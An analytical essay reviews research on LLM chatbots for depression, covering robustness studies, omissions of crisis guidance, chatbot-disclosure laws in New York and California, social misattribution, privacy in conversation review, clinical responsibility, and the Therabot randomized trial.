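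All the models got worse as the errors increased. In the classification task, the accuracy of Simpsybot, a specialised model, fell from 0.50 to 0.21. The quality of supportive replies fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.59 to 1.92. The specialised models' scores for replies generally fell less, but they started lower, between about 3.1 and 3.6, and so had less room to fall.

This is a rough test of general robustness. At the highest intensity, the program could delete each word with a 20% chance, which would remove about two of the eleven words in the "useless" sentence. If "useless" is one of them, a model has good reason to change its label. Some of the other perturbations altered negations, and "I want to be alone" means the opposite of "I don't want to be alone". Part of the decline may therefore come from models responding correctly to messages whose meaning had changed.

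Lin kept the patients' words the same but combined 11 models with different instructions, answer formats, scoring rules and versions of the transcript. This produced 880 "raters", each of which rated all 189 interviews. The participants had filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression, on which a score of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen. In the analysis of summed symptom scores, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%.

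Many of the raters looked accurate by AUC, a common measure of the probability that a randomly chosen participant with a positive screen gets a higher score than one without (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 reached opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants, on average. For example, typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but Mistral gave much higher scores overall. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive screen, the Qwen version would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and miss one.

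Some of the causes were trivial. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of participants flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Compressing Qwen2.5 7B and running it with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions, so it was not robust to small changes in the model itself.

Lin could partly correct this. Resetting each rater's threshold using the questionnaire results of 40 participants raised accuracy on the other participants from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement, to 20%. Raters whose scores stayed similar when Lin reworded the instructions also tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.71), so instability is a useful warning sign. But a stable rater can still be wrong, and choosing the most stable settings gave no better results than choosing a sensible default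 in advance.

Lin's study is also about general robustness, since it does not vary how patients express themselves. It gives strong evidence that small, uncalibrated open models rate depression unreliably. Its larger models ranked participants better, and the models answered without written reasoning, so the results may not hold for the best current chatbots. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it's unclear how much human raters would have disagreed.

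Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared models with people, although the cases came from general medicine and the 36 "clinicians" were medical students. They used 800 versions of patient cases, some of which changed or removed the patient's gender, while others made the language more hesitant or more colourful. GPT-4 also turned some cases into doctor-patient conversations or summaries. Four LLMs and the students decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources.

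The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original case predicts the answer after the change well. To calculate it, they summed P(*a*,*b*) × log[P(*a*,*b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] over the four possible pairs of yes-or-no answers, where *a* is the answer before the change and *b* is the answer after.

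On this measure, a model that answers "no" every time gets the same score as one that answers at random, even though its answers never change. This is because only one pair occurs, with a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The LLMs in the study gave nearly uniform answers, almost never recommending managing at home and almost always recommending further resources. Their low scores may therefore partly reflect this uniformity rather than sensitivity to style.

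The format of the cases, by contrast, affected the students more than the models. The students recommended home management over 30% more when they read summaries instead of the original cases, while the models' overall recommendations changed little. MedPerturb tests robustness in general rather than in depression specifically, but its results show that human judgement also depends on how a case is presented.

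### Tests closer to patients' language

A change of language is a perturbation if the meaning stays the same, but it can also introduce cultural differences. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu and Hu asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to rate depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe in English social media posts and their Chinese translations. Neither model did well in either language, with accuracies between 42% and 45%.

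Both models underestimated severity more often with the Chinese versions. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The shift was largest for moderate and severe depression, where an underestimate is most dangerous. Both models also gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most of the questionnaires about mental illness that Xu and Hu used.

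This mainly tests general robustness, because the two versions were supposed to mean the same thing. Xu and Hu cite research suggesting that people in China may express distress more through physical symptoms, but a translated English post still describes distress as its English-speaking author did. A test of contextualized robustness would need posts originally written in Chinese, and ratings from clinicians who know how their patients talk about depression.

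Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, came closer to what Ferrario and colleagues had in mind. They varied who was asking, the topic, the person's situation and the tone (for example, hopeless, ashamed or numb). Some of the situations came from online support forums. GPT-4o combined these elements into 2,075 messages, Llama 3.3 answered them, and three annotators checked each answer.

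They found invented or incorrect clinical content in 6.5% of the answers and omissions of important guidance in 13.2%. The omission rate was 18.7% for messages about experiencing and managing depression, and 36.2% for messages about crises and suicidality. Omissions may be harder for users to notice than false statements, since an answer can be warm and fluent without mentioning where to get urgent help.

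Ni and colleagues compared failures with successful answers to otherwise similar messages. In the messages that led to omissions, the description of the situation was longer (21.6 words on average, against 12.9) and had more subordinate clauses and unclear pronouns. The abstract also names tone as a risk factor, but tone did not differ significantly in these comparisons. The user's background did not differ significantly either, but this is weak evidence that background doesn't matter, because each gender label appeared in fewer than 2% of the messages.

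Ferrario and colleagues associate depression with simpler sentences, but in these results the omissions were more common after complicated ones. A chatbot that learned to recognise every marker of depression on their list might therefore still leave out urgent advice when someone describes a messy situation at length.

The study by Ni and colleagues tests contextualized robustness only in part. It varies features that matter when people ask for help, but an LLM wrote the messages, only one model answered them, and each message stood alone. To test whether a chatbot follows a patient's changing language, researchers would need messages from the same person in better and worse periods, and a clinician's assessment of how the person was doing each time.

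## The authors' recommendations and how they have fared

Ferrario and colleagues recommend collecting individual patients' messages over months, which can only come from patients who agree to share them. They also want chatbots to explain their limits, professionals to use chatbots as assistants, and researchers to test them in randomized trials. The paper discusses each proposal in at most two paragraphs, and most of the evidence on these proposals is more recent than the paper.

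### Disclaimers and reminders

Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a chatbot begin therapy sessions with a disclaimer and a short conversation about what it can and can't do, to keep users from expecting too much. In long-term use, it would return to the subject periodically. They cite no study showing that this works and say only that it could help.

Some laws now require a cruder measure, a regular reminder that the chatbot isn't human. In an opinion paper of February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may harm those who are isolated. They rely partly on other researchers' data, according to University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies found that people in relationships with chatbots know they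 are talking to a program and become attached anyway. Other evidence suggests that people confide in chatbots because they don't expect a program to judge them, and that confiding increases closeness. Some users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer the effects of reminders from these findings. They fear that a reminder could lead users to confide more and so become more attached, or make lonely people feel lonelier. They think that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They mention a young person who expressed this wish in a final message, but that doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

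Their worry about distress seems better founded than their worry about attachment. Reminding users that a chatbot is a program gives them no new reason to confide in it if they already know this, but the reminder could still hurt them when they are already distressed.

Supporters of reminders may also accept that users know they are talking to an AI. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores does, but he thinks people start to treat it as human and that an interruption slows the growth of attachment. So the disagreement is about whether interruptions weaken attachment, which an experiment could settle. In the closeness studies by Kleinert and colleagues, an LLM's replies created more closeness than human replies only when the LLM's were labelled as human-written. A label can apparently matter in a first encounter, but it may do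 much less after six months of daily conversation.

None of this counts against a good explanation at the start. If people learn that a program can guide them through exercises but that nobody will notice if they are in danger, they can act on that. The reminder "You are not talking to a human" usually tells them what they already know. But repeating even a good explanation carries some of the same risk as a reminder, and the 2024 paper gives no advice on when to do it.

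### What New York and California require

New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users of all ages clearly that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. In an interview with Higley (2026) for *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo says operators must also state that the companion can't feel human emotion, but the published section doesn't require this.

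The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises SB 243, a 2025 law that requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours and suggest a break. An earlier version of the bill, which the committee also analysed, would have required a notice to all users at the start and at least every three hours.

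The rules for minors will change under SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. The bill is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour rule. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must repeat the notice "periodically" in extended conversations, with no fixed interval. They must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. The bill does not postpone the deletion, and most California laws take effect on 1 January, so there may be six months in 2027 when neither rule applies.

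An adult with depression who knows that a companion chatbot is a program will get a reminder every three hours in New York. In California the same adult will usually get none, though an operator there may give all users the children's protections instead of checking ages. Neither state requires the explanation of capabilities that Ferrario and colleagues had in mind.

Another part of SB 1119 is closer to the authors' argument that humanization is a problem for designers first. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots that talk to children from claiming to be conscious, to be capable of emotion or to have a special understanding of the child, and from flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. These rules limit the human-like behaviour itself, but they cover adults only if the operator chooses to apply them to everyone.

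### Telling users which role a chatbot can fill

In *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) propose a more specific measure than a general disclaimer. They distinguish a chatbot's role (the behaviour people expect of it) from its persona (personality traits such as curiosity or politeness). A social misattribution occurs when a user assigns the chatbot a role or persona that its capabilities don't support. In their example, a person with depression takes an app designed only for therapeutic support to be a digital psychiatrist. After a few good conversations, the person also sees it as caring and accepting, and comes to expect expert advice and a real willingness to help.

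The proposal builds on Social Transparency, an existing framework for showing users who did what with an AI system, when and why. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini add a fifth question about which role and persona are justified and which ones the user has assigned. To help answer it, organisations would work with users from different cultures to publish lists of suitable and unsuitable roles and personas. Software would also monitor conversations for signs of misattribution and, above some risk threshold, warn the user and refer to the list.

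A list of roles seems useful and easy to write. "Practice partner for exercises your therapist gave you" is much clearer than "not a substitute for professional advice". The personas are harder to sort. The three authors accept that an LLM can simulate being concise or accurate but deny that it can genuinely simulate empathy, so their list would depend on the disputed argument about understanding. A company could avoid the dispute by listing what the program does, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations or can contact anyone in an emergency.

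It is also hard in practice to tell when a warning is needed. Someone who writes "thanks, doctor" may be joking, and a user who has stopped seeing their psychiatrist because of the chatbot may never mention it. False alarms could also be common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations involve a misattribution, and that the software detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It would issue 40 justified warnings and 95 unjustified ones.

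Timing is an even bigger problem. A message like "you're the only one who cares about me" would be a clear sign of misattribution, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder could do the most harm at moments like this. The software might do better to make the chatbot's next replies less intimate, or suggest a person to talk to, without telling the user they have made a mistake.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini leave developing both methods to future work. They suggest comparing the warnings with fixed disclaimers but report no such test.

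### Collecting and reviewing conversations

In their 2024 paper, Ferrario and colleagues recommend recording conversations between chatbots and different groups of patients with depression in controlled settings, to make chatbots respond better to patients' language. Researchers could add survey answers, clinical information, and audio and visual cues. Therapists and patients would then review the conversations and correct bad suggestions. The authors call this time-consuming but indispensable, and they acknowledge that people may talk differently at home.

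In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) kept the therapists but replaced the patients with simulations, to spare people with depression the effort and possible exposure to harmful replies. They tested a chatbot that used GPT-4o to deliver a first session of behavioural activation, a treatment in which people with depression plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. They also used GPT-4o to simulate the users. Starting from five descriptions of real cases, they varied features such as severity, age, openness and attitude to chatbots, which gave 2,112 possible users. They selected 48 because the ten psychotherapists assessing the conversations, eight of them still in training, did not have time for more.

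The therapists rated the chatbot's overall performance 4.94 on average on a seven-point scale. They also found specific faults that a general benchmark would probably miss, which is good evidence that review by therapists is worthwhile. The chatbot suggested an evening nap to one user, and a therapist thought the user might then stay in bed. In three conversations it never discussed what might get in the way of the plan. It also explained rewards poorly (3.92), so the researchers rewrote its instructions.

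The safety result deserves less weight. The chatbot got the highest safety rating in 44 of the 48 conversations, but the therapists found the simulated users only moderately realistic (3.75) and far too compliant, and a chatbot can easily stay safe with users who accept its suggestions. One therapist remarked that real patients usually begin by saying they can't think of anything good. Average quality also fell from 5.38 with mildly depressed users to 4.58 with severely depressed ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. Simulated users can reveal obvious faults before patients try a chatbot, but they can't supply the missing data on how patients write.

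Lo, Yu and colleagues involved patients directly in a Hong Kong project, reported in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (2026). They first surveyed 511 young psychiatric outpatients with various diagnoses and an average age of 15. According to the abstract, 66.2% had used general chatbots for emotional concerns, but in the results section the same figure refers to familiarity with such chatbots. Ten adults with diagnosed depression and eight clinicians then helped to design and try out CARES-MDD, a chatbot in Hong Kong Cantonese that supplements psychiatric care.

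Both groups tried the chatbot in supervised sessions and rated it favourably. Lo and colleagues used an unvalidated questionnaire and pooled the ratings of patients and clinicians, which would hide any disagreement between them. They also excluded people at acute risk of suicide, which is reasonable in early testing but leaves the hardest conversations untested. No one in the design group was in the age range the survey mostly covered.

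CARES-MDD uses local language, in line with the 2024 paper's recommendations, and the research team reviewed its content and replies every week. Its crisis detection is much less sensitive to context. The program suspends the conversation and displays emergency hotlines when certain keywords appear, such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up". A system like this could react to someone who is giving up smoking but miss someone who writes that their family would be better off without them. Weekly review would catch such a miss too late to help that person, though it could improve the program for others.

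Review also reduces patients' privacy. In the Hong Kong survey, concerns about privacy and fear of judgement were recurring reasons for not sharing emotional difficulties. Patients who know that a clinician will read their messages may leave out what they would have told a chatbot alone, which would make the record less useful. The 2024 paper doesn't discuss this loss of privacy when it recommends collecting the data. It does warn that people can extract personal information from LLMs that lack robustness, and a model fine-tuned on therapy conversations would contain a great deal of it. Researchers can remove names from a transcript, but they can't do much to disguise a recognisable voice or an unusual life story.

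Commercial products make the problem worse because companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have, as Campos-Castillo points out in the interview with Higley. Starting with a research project would be more defensible, with separate consent for review and for training and a right to withdraw before training begins.

### Who answers for an assistant

Ferrario and colleagues agree with Cheng and coauthors, who wrote about ChatGPT in psychiatry in 2023, that chatbots should assist mental health professionals and that someone should routinely monitor both the patients and the systems. They disagree with what they describe as Cheng and coauthors' view that psychiatrists should take full responsibility for any harm to patients who interact with the chatbot. Ferrario and colleagues reply that this would be justified only if psychiatrists could understand these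 systems in depth, which is unlikely.

The conclusion seems right, but the reason isn't very good. Psychiatrists prescribe antidepressants although nobody fully understands how the drugs work, and we still hold them responsible for choosing a suitable drug and watching for side effects, but not for a contaminated batch. Nobody, including its developers, understands a large model in depth, so if responsibility required such understanding, no one would be responsible.

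A better reason is that the psychiatrist has limited control over the chatbot. A psychiatrist may recommend one for practising exercises between appointments, but can't supervise a conversation at three in the morning, and the company may change the model the following week without telling the clinic. It would therefore be unfair to blame the psychiatrist for every reply, but reasonable to blame one who recommended the chatbot to someone in acute danger or ignored an alert from it.

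The 2024 paper calls for a framework that sets out the roles of developers, health care providers and users, but it doesn't say how to divide responsibility among them. One plausible division would make the developer responsible for the model's behaviour and any changes to it, the clinic for choosing and monitoring the product, and the psychiatrist for deciding whether it suits a particular patient. It would also have to specify who reads the conversations and how quickly, because a chatbot described as an "assistant" is treating the patient on its own if no professional checks its work.

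California's laws settle a small part of this for companion chatbots by placing duties on operators. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and SB 1119 also lets children and their parents sue over actual harm. Neither law determines what duties a psychiatrist has to a patient after recommending such a product.

### Trials, long-term effects and standards

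Ferrario and colleagues want developers to follow the practices of evidence-based mental health care, including randomized controlled trials and close study of long-term effects. The best-known trial of an LLM chatbot since then is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). It tested Therabot, which its developers had fine-tuned with expert help, in 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

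Depression scores improved in both groups, but more with Therabot:

| Time since start | Average fall with Therabot | Average fall on waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

The scale runs from 0 to 27, so a difference of 3.5 points is large enough for many people to notice. Dividing the differences by the spread of the changes gives an effect of about 0.6. The published effect sizes are higher (0.85 to 0.90) because the researchers calculated them from the odds ratios of a statistical model. Either result looks better than the 0.29 that He and colleagues found for older programs, although the studies they pooled used various comparison groups.

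After eight weeks, people on the waiting list, who didn't have the chatbot, had improved about half as much as Therabot's users. This comparison can't show why the users improved more. They might have benefited from the therapeutic techniques, the warm conversation, having something to do every day, or expecting to get better. People on a waiting list also know that they are missing out, and some may put off other efforts until their turn comes. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot works better than a workbook or a plainer chatbot, or that it works as well as a therapist.

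Researchers would answer more of these questions by using an active control, meaning a comparison group that also gets something to use. An older trial, for example, compared Woebot with a self-help e-book, though it lasted only two weeks. To test the argument about humanization, researchers could give two groups the same exercises from the same model, but have it express warmth and understanding to only one group.

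Participants' ratings of their therapeutic alliance with Therabot were similar to those patients give for human therapists. No group in the trial saw a therapist, so the comparison is with patients in other studies. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because alliance questionnaires commonly ask whether the patient feels that the therapist cares about them. A "yes" is a good sign if the therapist is human, but Ferrario, Termine and Facchini would call it a social misattribution if the therapist is a chatbot. Researchers should therefore report agreement on goals and tasks separately from the emotional bond, and also ask users what they think the chatbot is.

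The eight-week trial was too short to study dependence, or what happens when a company withdraws a chatbot that someone has relied on for a year. Trial staff also monitored conversations and could step in, so the results may not hold for an app that people use unsupervised.

The 2024 paper recommends a standards framework like the ones for patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the benefits and harms of treatment options. Experts from several countries developed quality criteria for these aids through a Delphi process, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds to work towards agreement. The same method could produce criteria for chatbots, for example on how they describe their role or respond to a crisis. Unlike a leaflet, an LLM chatbot produces new replies in every conversation and may run on a different model after its review, so its developers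 would need to repeat at least some of the tests after each major change.

SB 1119 contains a rule of this kind. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. They must also undergo independent audits from 2029, or from 2032 if their revenue is under $500 million. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health problems, unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. For adults, the law requires neither a risk assessment nor evidence that a chatbot helps with depression.
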